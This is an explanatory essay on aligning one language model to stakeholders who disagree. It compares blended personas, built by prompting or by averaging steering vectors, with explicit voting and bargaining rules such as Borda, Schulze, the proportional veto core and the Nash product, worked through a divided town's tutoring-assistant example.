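# Aligning One AI Model to Many People: Blended Personas and Explicit Social Choice

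## The problem of aligning one model to people who disagree

A large language model is a computer program that writes text. Its developers first train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, then train it further so that its answers fit what people want and value. Researchers call this second step alignment. A company typically aligns one model and offers it to everyone, but the people it serves disagree, and some of their disagreements are about values. More data cannot remove this difficulty. The model's stakeholders are the people and groups whom its behaviour affects and whose values should count. Aggregation means turning their many preferences or judgments into one decision or one pattern of behaviour.

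There are two main ways to align one model to people who disagree. The first is to ask or steer the model to act as a single imagined person who blends everyone's values. The second is to record each stakeholder's preferences separately and combine them with a stated voting or bargaining rule. Developers have mostly built commercial models with a process that doesn't quite match either approach, so it helps to start there.

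### How preferences get into a model

The quickest way to change how a model behaves is to describe a character for it to adopt. A model told to answer as a retired history teacher or a devout Catholic will change its tone and often the opinions it expresses. Such a character or viewpoint is called a persona.

Lasting defaults come from further training, most notably reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual sequence. Developers show human annotators two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then use these comparisons to train a reward model, usually another neural network, to give any answer a numerical score. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

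The standard reward model ties the scores to the comparisons with one formula. If $r(y)$ is the score of answer $y$, the chance that an annotator prefers $y$ to a rival $y'$ is

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and with a gap of 2, the higher-scoring response has about an 88 percent chance. The formula uses the same $r$ for every annotator. Suppose sixty out of a hundred annotators prefer $y$. The best-fitting gap is then about 0.4 (the natural logarithm of 60/40), whether all hundred share a slight preference for $y$ but choose inconsistently, or sixty are certain that $y$ is better and forty are equally certain that it is worse.

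Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. Where annotators really do hold different values, there is no common truth to recover, and the fitting procedure settles the conflict anyway. That is implicit aggregation: aggregation inside a model or a training objective, with no stated rule. (It does follow a rule of sorts, since under idealised conditions the scores rank answers as an old voting method, the Borda count, would.)

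Developers can also replace many of the human comparisons with comparisons by another model, which judges pairs of answers against a constitution, a written list of principles. They then train the reward model on these judgments. Somebody still has to write the list, and Conitzer and colleagues note that the method's inventors put theirs together "in a fairly ad-hoc way" for research purposes.

Companies have been fairly open about this problem. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) cites the 2022 paper behind OpenAI's use of RLHF, in which the researchers conceded that no system can match everyone's preferences at once. They said they had aligned their model to a specific reference group, and that it reflected their own preferences and those of their hired labellers.

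### A town that disagrees about its past

Suppose a school district runs one tutoring assistant for all its pupils, and a pupil asks about a disputed episode in local history. The district has three candidate answers. A gives only the majority's account. C adds the main dissent to that account, and B is a vaguer version of C.

Of a hundred stakeholders, sixty (group X) rank the answers A, C, B, and the other forty (group Y) rank them C, B, A. The full list of everyone's rankings or scores is called the preference profile. Rankings don't show how much anyone cares, so it also helps to have utilities, which are numbers, here from 0 to 10, for how good each person finds each answer. Two quite different sets of utilities fit group Y's ranking.

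| Answer | X (60 people) | Y (40 people), strong dislike of A | Y (40 people), mild dislike of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: majority's account only | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| C: majority's account and main dissent | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| B: vaguer version of C | 5 | 9 | 9 |

If annotators from this town compare the answers in pairs and each picks the one they prefer, sixty choose A over C, sixty choose A over B, and all hundred choose C over B. These results are the same whether Y's dislike of A is strong or mild, but the total utilities are not. With strong dislike, A yields 600 points, C yields 760 and B yields 660. With mild dislike, A yields 920, and C and B are unchanged. So a district that wants the greatest total satisfaction should choose C if the dislike is strong and A if it is mild, but it could not tell which is the case from any number of these comparisons.

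Adding up the numbers is itself a choice, which treats a 10 from one parent as equal to a 10 from another and gives no special protection to people who lose badly. But the missing information is a general problem, and Halpern and colleagues show that it persists when people choose with some randomness. Unless the chance of picking an answer rises linearly with the strength of the preference, two populations can produce identical comparison rates and still differ in total satisfaction.

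### Could each family have its own answer?

An obvious reply is that the district need not choose. Give X's children A, give Y's children C, and there is nothing to aggregate.

Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that training on pooled preferences serves an average user who may not exist. If 60 percent of annotators like direct answers and 40 percent like caveats, the model learns to be direct, and someone in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a model that suits them on none of the three. Adapting to that person doesn't make the model worse for the majority. Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30 percent over unpersonalised models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text, but LaMP mostly covers tasks like headlines and product ratings, which don't involve people's convictions.

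*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) provides evidence closer to value conflict. The study used 152 value profiles from a nationally representative survey and 1,501 written scenarios in which values conflict. Personalisation worked best when the method first identified which of a user's values were relevant to the question. It worked less well when the prompt included the whole profile or when the method used demographics. The gains also varied with users' priorities, so a personalised service would not serve everyone equally well either.

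In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) model a market in which companies with different agendas commit to how their AI systems will converse, and each user then picks the system that helps them most. Suppose that, for each user, some combination of the companies' interests matches the user's own. If companies can tailor their systems to each user, every user ends up nearly as well off in every equilibrium as with a perfectly aligned model that has only the information all the companies share. If each company must offer everyone the same system, then even under this condition there can be equilibria in which the systems reveal almost nothing useful, because a company may withhold information from everyone to stop some users from making choices it dislikes. The argument is limited by its assumption that each user's payoff depends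 only on the state of the world and that user's own action, not on what other users hear or do.

That assumption does not hold in the school district. Parents in Y may object to A mainly because their neighbours' children will learn it, and parents in X may feel the same about C. Separate answers satisfy people's preferences about what they themselves receive, but not their preferences about what others receive.

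Gârbacea's limits on personalisation are roughly as follows. Style, tone, length and level of expertise can be personalised. Value-laden topics need safeguards, such as transparency and user control. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and content that harms third parties must stay the same for everybody. The tutoring question is awkward because it falls into both of the last two categories, since it involves values in interpreting the episode and facts about what happened.

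Two older examples illustrate the boundary. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a group choosing a restaurant, whose members can eat in different places if they disagree sharply enough. A national government adopting a system that affects all its citizens cannot do the same without, in effect, splitting the country. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, considers a self-driving car that learns its driving style from its occupants. The occupants may like to go fast, but the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in how the car drives.

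Personalisation has drawbacks even where it is feasible. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, identify three: models bring up personal details where they are irrelevant, narrow the range of what a user sees, and agree too readily with the user's opinions. A history tutor that tells each child what the family already believes would have the last two problems.

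Even a fully personalised service has to do some aggregation, because it needs a default for users it knows nothing about and limits on what any user may change. OpenAI wrote in *Collective alignment* (2025), a report on a survey of about a thousand people, that no single set of behaviours will ever suit everyone, and that this is why it invests in personalisation. It added that defaults are still powerful and that on some questions no single default will satisfy everybody, and it raised the possibility of several defaults for different value systems. The company's October 2026 revision, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, still sets out one public description of how its models should behave, now organised around five values.

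### What "pluralism" can mean

People who want models to respect disagreement often ask for pluralism, but the term is ambiguous. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) separates three meanings, which differ widely when applied to the town's quarrel.

Overton pluralism puts the whole range of reasonable views into the response. It is named after the Overton window, the political science term for the opinions a public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. A model is Overton-pluralistic if its output covers $W(x)$, the set of all reasonable answers to question $x$, and a single response can do this by synthesising them. C comes close. The difficulty is deciding which answers belong in the window. If this is done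 badly, the assistant gives a fringe claim the same weight as a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, which the models of 2024 did poorly.

Steerable pluralism means the model can take on a chosen viewpoint, such as a value, a culture or a school of thought, and answer faithfully from it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that personalisation is a case of this, with the individual user's values as the viewpoint. Someone must decide which viewpoints to allow. Broad labels also risk stereotyping, since "answer as a member of group Y" may produce a caricature of a group whose members differ.

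A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a reference population would. If every stakeholder in the town gave their favourite answer, the assistant would give A 60 percent of the time and C 40 percent. Researchers want this when they use a model to simulate a survey, but in a classroom it would make what a pupil learned depend on luck. Sorensen and colleagues themselves say that the randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control. The approach also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, unless the developer filters them out.

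Overton pluralism looks like the natural choice among these for a shared tutor. However, presenting both sides is option C, which sixty of the hundred stakeholders rank below A. A district that adopts C is therefore taking a position in the dispute and owes X a reason. C may still be the fair answer, as many people will first assume.

### Whose preferences, and what combines them

Any design for a shared model has to settle whose preferences count and how to combine them. Baum calls these choices standing and aggregation, and adds a third, measurement, which is how designers find out what those people value. Baum argues that designers cannot leave these choices to the AI, because whatever procedure it used would already contain an answer to them. A vote on who may vote likewise depends on who can already vote, as when men in the United States and elsewhere voted to give women the vote. Baum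 concludes that society has no single aggregate view for a machine to find, so designers who defer to society still have to make ethical choices.

Standing and measurement together determine whose preferences are used. Real people may state their own preferences. Simulated representatives, each a model or agent that stands for one particular person or group, may predict them. Or a model may imagine a blended persona, one person who combines several stakeholders' values, and then the preferences belong to no particular person.

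People's preferences can be combined by the model's own judgment, by a training objective (as in RLHF), or by a stated rule. Explicit social choice applies a stated voting or bargaining rule to separately recorded preferences. The choice of rule matters. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known voting rules pick three different winners from the same ballots. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025; Kevin Baum, not the earlier author Seth Baum) concludes that choosing an aggregation procedure is itself a moral decision, and warns that learned models can hide it. This partly favours stated rules, because writing a rule down lets people see the choice and argue about it, but it does not make the choice right.

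| | The model or its training combines them | A stated rule combines them |
|---|---|---|
| Real people's preferences | RLHF | Voting or bargaining over recorded preferences |
| Simulated people's preferences | A model imagines several people and writes a synthesis | Simulated representatives vote |
| An imagined blend | Blended persona | Only one voice, so nothing to combine |

Three of the four main proposals fit this grid neatly. The blended persona and voting over real people's recorded preferences differ on both questions. Simulating each person and then voting keeps the stated rule but replaces the real voters with simulations. This takes far fewer resources to run on every prompt, but makes the results depend on how accurate the simulations are.

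The fourth proposal, asking the public to write the constitution, spans two cells. Real people propose principles and a stated rule can select among them, but the model then decides what those principles imply for each question. Suppose the town adopts the principle that the assistant should treat contested history fairly. Everyone in X and Y could sincerely vote for that, and the model would then have to choose between A and C.

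## The case for one blended persona

If people vote for "fairness", the model still has to choose between A and C. Supporters of a blended persona accept that the model has to exercise judgment somewhere, and they try to make that judgment good. They want the model to answer as one person who cares about everything that X and Y care about, in proportion to their numbers. A good teacher in a divided town does something similar. The teacher knows what the families believe, why they believe it and how much it matters to them, and uses that knowledge, rather than a poll of the parents before each lesson, to find something to say that most of them can accept.

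### Three ways to build a blend

The easiest way to blend the views is with a prompt. The district could tell the model that it speaks for a town where 60% of people hold X's view and 40% hold Y's, describe both views, and ask for the answer of a single person who holds them in those proportions. Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) used prompts of this kind in *Silent Arbitration*, with two roles of equal standing. In one version, they named both roles and asked the model to answer "from this single, combined identity". In another, they merged the two descriptions without naming either role.

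The district could instead ask each of the hundred stakeholders for a paragraph in their own words, put all the paragraphs into one prompt and ask the model for one answer to the pupil's question. The prompt would then include people's reasons as well as their positions. The model would weigh them in a single call and leave no record of how it combined the hundred statements into one answer. Experiments could test whether people like the answers.

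The most literal kind of blend happens inside the model. A language model represents each fragment of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises that list layer by layer before it picks the next word. To find the direction that corresponds to a viewpoint, researchers collect responses that express it and responses that don't, average the activations over each set, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a steering vector. Adding it to the activations while the model writes pushes the text towards that viewpoint, with no retraining. For several stakeholders, the developer adds a weighted average:

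$$h' = h + \alpha \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $v_i$ is the vector for viewpoint $i$, $w_i$ is its weight and $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. For the town, the sum is $0.6\,v_X + 0.4\,v_Y$.

All three methods depend on the model accurately representing what X and Y think, and whether it does is a separate empirical question.

### What one voice can do

A persona is practical because it can answer questions nobody voted on. The town has ranked three answers to one question, but pupils will ask hundreds of others, such as whether a street should keep its name or whether the people involved were bad people, and the ranking doesn't settle any of them. A persona carries over to new questions because it is a point of view, and for the same reason its answers should be consistent. If a district held a separate vote on each question, its assistant could tell the majority's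 story in one answer and assume the dissenters' version in another.

A blend can also reflect how strongly people feel, which the town's rankings leave out. A paragraph from a Y parent would probably show whether they hate A or just like it less than the alternatives.

People's reasons can also lead to an answer that was on nobody's list. Suppose Y objects to A because it leaves out the names of the people who died, and X doesn't mind including them. A fourth answer, D, could give the majority's account with the names. If everyone would rate D at 8 out of 10, it would give the town 800 points, against 760 for C. A vote over A, B and C could not have picked D. Supporters of voting can fairly reply that the district could add D to the ballot, but somebody has to come up with it first, and a model that has read the reasons is well placed to do so.

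The remaining advantage is cost. One persona needs one model call per question, where a panel of simulated people needs many.

### The impartial observer

The idea of judging for a group by imagining oneself as its members is much older than language models. Its best-known modern version comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who worked it out in the 1950s. Imagine an observer who is about to become one of the people affected by a decision, with an equal chance of becoming each of them, and who will take on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. If the observer maximises expected utility, they will choose the option $o$ with the highest average:

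$$W(o) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(o)$$

The lottery is imaginary. The observer uses it to evaluate one answer for everybody, which is different from drawing one persona at random to write the answer.

In the town, the observer has a 60 percent chance of being in X and a 40 percent chance of being in Y, so the averages are the town's total utilities divided by a hundred. C beats A by 7.6 to 6 if Y strongly dislikes A, and A beats C by 9.2 to 7.6 if the dislike is mild. The two tie when Y rates A at 4. An ideal blend would choose C below that rating and A above it, but a rule that uses only the rankings cannot make that distinction.

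Harsanyi also reached a sum of utilities through a theorem published in 1955, which *A Story of Consistency* (2023) summarises. Suppose each person's preferences and the group's preferences all follow expected utility theory, and the group respects unanimous agreement among its members. Then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. The theorem does not determine the weights. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that equal weights come from the argument about having an equal chance of being anyone.

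The difficulty is putting X's and Y's numbers on one scale. Someone's choices, including choices between gambles, show how their own preferences compare with each other, but not how one person's 10 compares with another's, because doubling all of a person's utilities would predict the same choices. Suppose one point on Y's scale is worth $k$ points on X's. With strong dislike, A's lead over C is $2.4 - 4k$, so A wins if $k$ is below 0.6. With mild dislike, the lead is $2.4 - 0.8k$, so C wins if $k$ is above 3. Harsanyi thought that people are alike enough for a sympathetic observer to make such comparisons, and parents do make them between their children. A blended persona leaves these comparisons to the model. This has some plausibility, since the model has learned from a huge amount of writing about how things matter to people, but nobody can look up the $k$ it used.

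Harsanyi's theorem also requires everyone to share the same beliefs about the facts, but X and Y disagree about what happened as well as about what children should hear. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) shows that maximising a fixed weighted sum of utilities is inappropriate when the people served hold different beliefs. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) discusses one approach, which is to use a single set of probabilities, such as the aggregating agent's own, and work out what each person would want if they accepted it. This has some appeal for a tutor, which shouldn't repeat a false date just because sixty people believe it. But the model's assessment of the evidence then decides part of the dispute, and some parents may no longer recognise the preferences it ascribes to them.

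Most actual blends also differ from Harsanyi's observer, because they average people's positions before judging an answer, while the observer judges the answer from every position and then averages the verdicts. With steering vectors this difference is literal, because the arithmetic combines the vectors without using anyone's utility for an answer.

### Averaging viewpoints inside the model

*BILLY* (Pai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that averaged vectors can work. The researchers merged personas, such as an environmentalist and a creative professional, by extracting a vector for each, taking the plain mean, and adding it at the model's twentieth layer with a strength of 2. They tested the method on four sets of creative tasks, such as listing unusual uses for a mug or ways in which a brick resembles a stone.

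The merged vector scored higher on originality than nearly all the alternatives. In a task that asked Llama-3.1-8B to list things with a given property, a judge model gave the plain model 2.57 out of 5, a prompt describing several roles 3.10, a structured discussion among several models 3.46, and the merged vector 4.53. Eleven volunteers also rated the merged vector's answers the most original and most detailed. The merged vector cost about $0.30 per 10,000 questions and took 19 seconds per question, compared with $25.50 and 513 seconds for the discussion.

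Merging the vectors did seem to combine the personas' ideas. When Pai and colleagues asked the model to redesign a hospital, it proposed community gardens with the environmentalist vector alone, and "fractal forests" growing in glass domes with the merged vector. A prompt that asked for both personas shifted the model's activations towards the creative professional and away from the environmentalist, while the merged vector shifted them towards both.

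This result is encouraging for blends, but it doesn't test how they handle disagreement, because an environmentalist and an artist have no conflict over the uses of a mug. Every combination that included the creative professional also scored very well, so the creative professional may account for much of the gain.

Later work has found that vectors interfere with each other even when the viewpoints are compatible. In *SYNC*, Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues (2026) merged sets of three or four undesirable traits, such as power-seeking and wealth-seeking, and measured how much each trait increased with steering strength. In one set of tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the slopes for the merged vector ranged from about zero to 0.07. Their method, which keeps the vectors separate and applies each at whichever layer is most receptive to it at that moment, gave slopes from 0.10 to 0.37. It did better in 21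 of 28 comparisons.

I don't think this result clearly counts against averaging. The mean of four vectors contains only a quarter of each, so dilution may explain some of the weakness. And when Wicaksana and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately, most of the improvement came from adding the averaged vector at every layer while the model processed the prompt.

The weights are a more serious problem for anyone who wants the blend to represent a population. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) found that vectors for different traits differed in length by a factor of 1.4 to 2.8, depending on the layer. If Y's vector is 1.5 times as long as X's, then weights of 60 for X and 40 for Y push equally hard towards both traits ($0.6 \times 1 = 0.4 \times 1.5$). A developer can rescale the vectors to equal length, but it is far from clear that equal lengths mean equal influence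 on the text. *ORBIT* instead rotates the activations once, within the space that all the vectors span, towards whichever traits the current text most opposes. It reports stronger and better balanced control than other training-free methods. But it drops the fixed weights, so a town's 60–40 split no longer sets the blend.

Vectors can also be too similar. In *VIAS*, Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 21 workplace values in the usual way, and those for different values were nearly identical. Their cosine similarity was between 0.91 and 0.94, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite. The vectors had mostly captured a general tendency to comply. If X's and Y's vectors had a similarity of 0.92, swapping the weights from 60/40 to 40/60 would turn the combined vector by less than five degrees, so it would hardly matter which group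 was the majority.

Mittal and colleagues reduced the overlap by comparing responses to prompts that differed in only one value. When they steered models with the new vectors and also listed the relevant values in the prompt, the responses satisfied all of those values in 70 to 75 percent of scenarios, depending on the model. The rate was 60 to 72 percent with the prompt alone and 62 to 66 percent with the vectors alone. The vectors therefore seemed more useful as a supplement to a written instruction than as a replacement for one.

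### When the viewpoints are opposed

Now suppose that Y's vector is the exact opposite of X's, so that $v_Y = -v_X$. The blend is

$$0.6\,v_X + 0.4\,v_Y = 0.6\,v_X - 0.4\,v_X = 0.2\,v_X$$

This leaves 20 percent of the majority's direction and nothing of the minority's. If the town were split 50/50, the vectors would cancel, $h'$ would equal $h$, and the model would give its default, unsteered answer.

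Those defaults needn't be neutral. When Lee and colleagues gave models no persona, the answers did not always fall midway between those of the two opposed roles. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) describes a direct test of such leanings, in which a model is given eight business decisions with no further guidance and ranks shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability by priority.

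Supporters of blending reasonably reply that real opponents usually agree on a good deal. Both X and Y want their children to know the town's history and to be kind to their neighbours. If $s$ is the shared part of their views and $d$ is the disputed part, then $v_X = s + d$ and $v_Y = s - d$, and the blend is $s + 0.2d$. It keeps all the common ground and leans towards the majority only by the size of the majority's margin, which sounds like a moderate compromise.

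In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) found some support for this picture. They extracted vectors for 20 human values and subtracted the direction common to all 20. They compared the remaining directions with a psychological theory that arranges values in a circle, with conflicting values on opposite sides. The rank correlation was as high as 0.51 in a model without instruction training, and 0.33 in the instruction-trained version. Steering towards one value also tended to suppress the opposing ones. Real value vectors therefore oppose each other only partly, so they should cancel only partly too.

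Even so, $s + 0.2d$ is not equivalent to answer C, which tells the pupil that there are two accounts and what they are. The averaged vector makes the model favour one account slightly, and the subtraction cancels out the dissent.

A developer could avoid the subtraction by not averaging. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (Zai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extracted a single direction from the responses of characters who scored high on two personality traits at once. Combinations of the two separate trait vectors only partly reproduced this joint direction. By analogy, the district might build its persona from the words of people who feel drawn to both accounts, perhaps because they have relatives on each side. Nobody seems to have tried this with a value conflict, but it is closer than any weighted sum to what people mean by a person who understands both sides.

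### Opposed convictions in one prompt

A capable model given descriptions of both groups could in principle write something like C or D, because opposing prompts don't cancel out as opposite numbers do. But the studies so far suggest that models' answers often favor one group instead.

Lee and colleagues gave five small and mid-sized models pairs of opposed roles, such as conservative and progressive, buyer and seller, or a believer in strict moral duties and a utilitarian. The prompts didn't give either role priority. The models acknowledged a conflict 72 percent of the time when asked directly whether the roles were compatible, but only 22 percent of the time when doing ordinary tasks. One role dominated in 45 percent of the task responses, the model wrote a compromise in 30 percent, and it presented the two views separately in 23 percent.

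The compromises weren't always even-handed either. One judge model judged 35 percent of them to be off the midpoint between the roles, and a second judged 54 percent to be, so the exact share is uncertain. But the lean could be large. Between buyer and seller, 62 percent of the compromises favoured the buyer.

The wording of the prompt greatly affected the form of the answer. Prompts that described two simultaneous personas produced more responses that set out both views, while prompts that merged the descriptions into one unnamed person, the purest form of blend, produced more responses in which one side dominated. A district that wants something like C should probably not ask the model to be a single merged person.

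Stating the weights may help less than one would hope. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) told ten models how strongly to hold or reject various values, on a scale from −2 to +2. Similar values combined much as the numbers implied. With opposed values, the models tended to favour one and neglect the other. When the researchers specified five values at once, the one marked +2 largely determined the result. If "sixty percent" works like "+2", a persona with 60/40 convictions could behave much like simple majority rule.

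Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PICACO*, call this difficulty the instruction bottleneck and try to fix it by improving the instruction. Their method samples many responses, keeps those that best express all the intended values, rewrites the instruction to make such responses more likely, and repeats. For a set of four values that included hedonism and universalism, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 2.66 out of 5 with no instruction, 2.73 with a plain one and 3.14 with the optimised one. Scores still tended to fall as the number of values rose from two to eight.

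One of their examples makes me doubt how far this helps with real disputes. Asked to express both tradition and hedonism, the model with the optimised instruction wrote that the two are complementary. That makes sense for ways of living, since a person can both honour their ancestors and enjoy dinner, but not for conflicting accounts of who started a fight. Jiang and colleagues also noticed that responses could score well by mentioning the intended values without really addressing the question, so they adjusted the scores to penalise this.

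The models in these experiments were mostly small or are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about the best current systems. Jiang and colleagues found that even the plain instruction worked better with o4-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers, than with the other two models they compared. The disclosure gap also looks fixable, since the models in Lee and colleagues' study usually recognised the conflict when asked. The district could require its assistant to list the points on which X and Y cannot both get what they want before it writes an answer, and could show that list to parents. Parents would then know what the model had to decide, but not how it weighed one family against another.

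## The case for explicit voting and bargaining rules

With an explicit rule, the district decides how to weigh one family's preferences against another's before any pupil asks a question. It records what each person wants, applies a published formula, and lets anyone with the ballots repeat the calculation. Parents who dislike the result can say whether they object to the list of voters, the ballot or the formula.

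Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers who train on human feedback have already decided who gives input, in what form, and how to combine it, whether or not they thought of these as decisions. Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, has dealt with such questions since the 1950s, so developers could use its results and avoid repeating old mistakes. They expect systems built this way to be fairer, easier for the public to accept, and better at judging facts, because a diverse group is less likely to miss something important. The last benefit is doubtful in the town, because voting tends to find the truth when people make different mistakes, and sixty people who all learned the same account at school may well make the same one.

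### Who votes, and on what

A district can't ask everyone about everything. It could draw a representative sample, as the organisers of citizens' assemblies do, let people elect representatives, or let each person pass their vote to someone they trust. Conitzer and colleagues note that small children can't easily state their preferences, so somebody may have to represent them. This is a problem for a tutoring assistant, because its users are children and the choice of who represents them could easily decide the vote.

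The input collected from people should be natural to give, informative about their values, and usable in training. Few formats do well on all three. Free-text comments are easy to write and informative, but developers in 2024 had no good way to train on them directly. Rankings are easy to train on but less informative.

Conitzer and colleagues propose adding a step to RLHF to combine people's input. A jury, rather than a single annotator, ranks each set of answers, a voting rule combines the jury's rankings into one, and the reward model learns from the combined ranking. The proposal is meant to make the developer name the voting rule. It is still mostly a proposal, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes parts of the work on explicit rules as "preprint-level rather than settled practice".

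### Rules that use only rankings

Plurality picks the option with the most first places. In the town, A has 60, C has 40 and B has none, so A wins. A also beats both B and C by 60 to 40 in head-to-head majority votes, which makes it the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other option head-to-head.

The Borda count gives an option one point for each option ranked below it and adds up the points across voters. Each ballot from X gives A two points and C one, and each ballot from Y gives C two points and B one. C gets 60 + 80 = 140 points, A gets 120 and B gets 40. C wins because nobody ranks it last, while forty people rank A last.

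Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. In the example from Conitzer and colleagues with 23 voters and three different winners, 12 voters prefer option P to Q, 13 prefer Q to R, and 15 prefer R to P, so the majorities form a cycle. The Schulze method picks the Condorcet winner when there is one. Otherwise it compares chains of majority wins, where each chain is only as strong as its weakest win. The chain from Q to P through R has a strength of 13, while P's direct win over Q has a strength of 12. Q's direct win over R has a strength of 13, while the chain from R to Q through P has a strength of 12. Q wins because it has the stronger chain against both P and R. The Borda count picks R from the same ballots, with 25 points to Q's 24 and P's 20. Instant runoff, which removes the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, picks P.

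The town has a Condorcet winner, so the Schulze method simply picks A.

The proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981, starts from what people refuse to accept. It contains the options left when every coalition may block a share of the options in proportion to its size. *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) gives the exact version. With $m$ options and $n$ voters, a coalition of $k$ voters can block

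$$v = \left\lceil \frac{mk}{n} \right\rceil - 1$$

options, where the brackets mean rounding up. The coalition blocks an option if all its members prefer at least $m - v$ others to it. Y's forty people can block $\lceil 1.2 \rceil - 1 = 1$ option, and they all prefer the other two to A, so A is out. X's sixty can also block one, and they all prefer the other two to B. No coalition can block C, so the core contains only C.

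Removing B leaves two options. Y can block $\lceil 0.8 \rceil - 1 = 0$ of them and X can block one, so the core contains only A. The Borda count also switches to A, by 60 points to 40. The result changes even though B could not have won, since all hundred people prefer C to B. (B is a clone of C, meaning that every voter ranks the two next to each other.) Whoever decides whether B is on the ballot can therefore determine whether A or C wins.

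Moulin proved that the veto core is never empty, but it doesn't always pick a single winner. *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) gives an example with five voters and five candidates in which the core contains four of the candidates. A district that used the veto core would often need a tie-breaking rule and would have to justify that rule separately.

### Rules that use strength of preference

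Other rules need utilities. The utilitarian sum picks the option with the largest total. Maximin picks the option whose worst-off person does best. The Nash product, from the mathematician John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining, picks the option that maximises

$$\prod_i \left(u_i(o) - d_i\right)$$

where $d_i$ is what person $i$ gets if there is no agreement. If anyone gains nothing from an option, its product is zero.

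At least when everyone's $d_i$ is zero, all three rules pick C if Y strongly dislikes A and pick A if the dislike is mild, but they switch at different ratings. The sum, like the impartial observer, chooses C if Y rates A below 4. The Nash product chooses C if Y rates A below about 4.65, the solution of $10^{60}a^{40} = 6^{60}10^{40}$. Maximin chooses C if Y rates A below 6, even if Y has only one member. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) points out a weakness in both the average and the minimum. The average gives even and uneven distributions the same score if they have the same total, and the minimum can stay the same when somebody other than the worst-off person gains.

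The Nash product avoids one problem with the impartial observer. If one person's numbers all double, including their $d_i$, every option's product doubles and the winner stays the same. So the district doesn't need to know how many of X's points one of Y's points is worth. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists this as one of four conditions that together single out Nash's solution. The others are that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse, that people in identical positions get identical treatment, and that removing an option that wasn't chosen doesn't change the outcome.

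The comparison between people is still there, though, in the $d_i$. Suppose Y's dislike is mild, but Y's parents could move their children to another tutor that they rate at 7. Y's gain is then only 1 from A and 3 from C, so C replaces A as the option with the highest product. The people with the better alternative get more of what they want, which is realistic as a description of bargaining but less attractive as a principle for a public service.

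Nash's solution also conflicts with the expected utility theory behind Harsanyi's argument. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) proves that no aggregation rule can both satisfy its rationality condition and agree with Nash's solution. For example, if two people face options worth (10, 0) and (0, 10), each option has a product of zero. A fair coin flip between them gives each person an expected 5, for a product of 25. Nash's rule therefore ranks the coin flip above both of its possible outcomes, which an expected utility maximiser never does. Many people would flip the coin anyway, because it gives both sides a chance.

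| Rule | Y strongly dislikes A | Y mildly dislikes A | If B is taken off the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A | A | No change |
| Schulze | A | A | No change |
| Borda | C | C | A in both cases |
| Proportional veto core | C | C | A in both cases |
| Utilitarian sum | C | A | No change |
| Nash product (with $d_i = 0$) | C | A | No change |
| Maximin | C | A | No change |

A district's choice of rule therefore decides what kind of complaint counts. Under plurality or Schulze, sixty people who agree get their way on every question. The Borda count and the veto core protect people from their last choice, but options that nobody wants can change their results. The other three take account of how strongly people feel, so they depend on everyone reporting that honestly. Someone who wanted A could get it by arguing for Schulze, or by arguing for Borda and leaving B off the list. Publishing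 the rule doesn't prevent this, but it lets an opponent work out what happened.

### Arrow's theorem

The best-known result in social choice theory seems to threaten the whole project. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
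- The group ranking is complete and transitive, so if A is at least as good as C, and C as B, then A is at least as good as B.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two. This is independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No single person's preferences always decide the group's.

Each rule above violates at least one of these conditions. Suppose Y's members changed their minds about B and ranked the answers C, A, B. Nobody would have changed their view of A against C, but the Borda winner would switch from C to A, by 160 points to 140. Deciding every pair by majority vote does meet the independence condition, but the group's ranking can be circular, as it was with P, Q and R.

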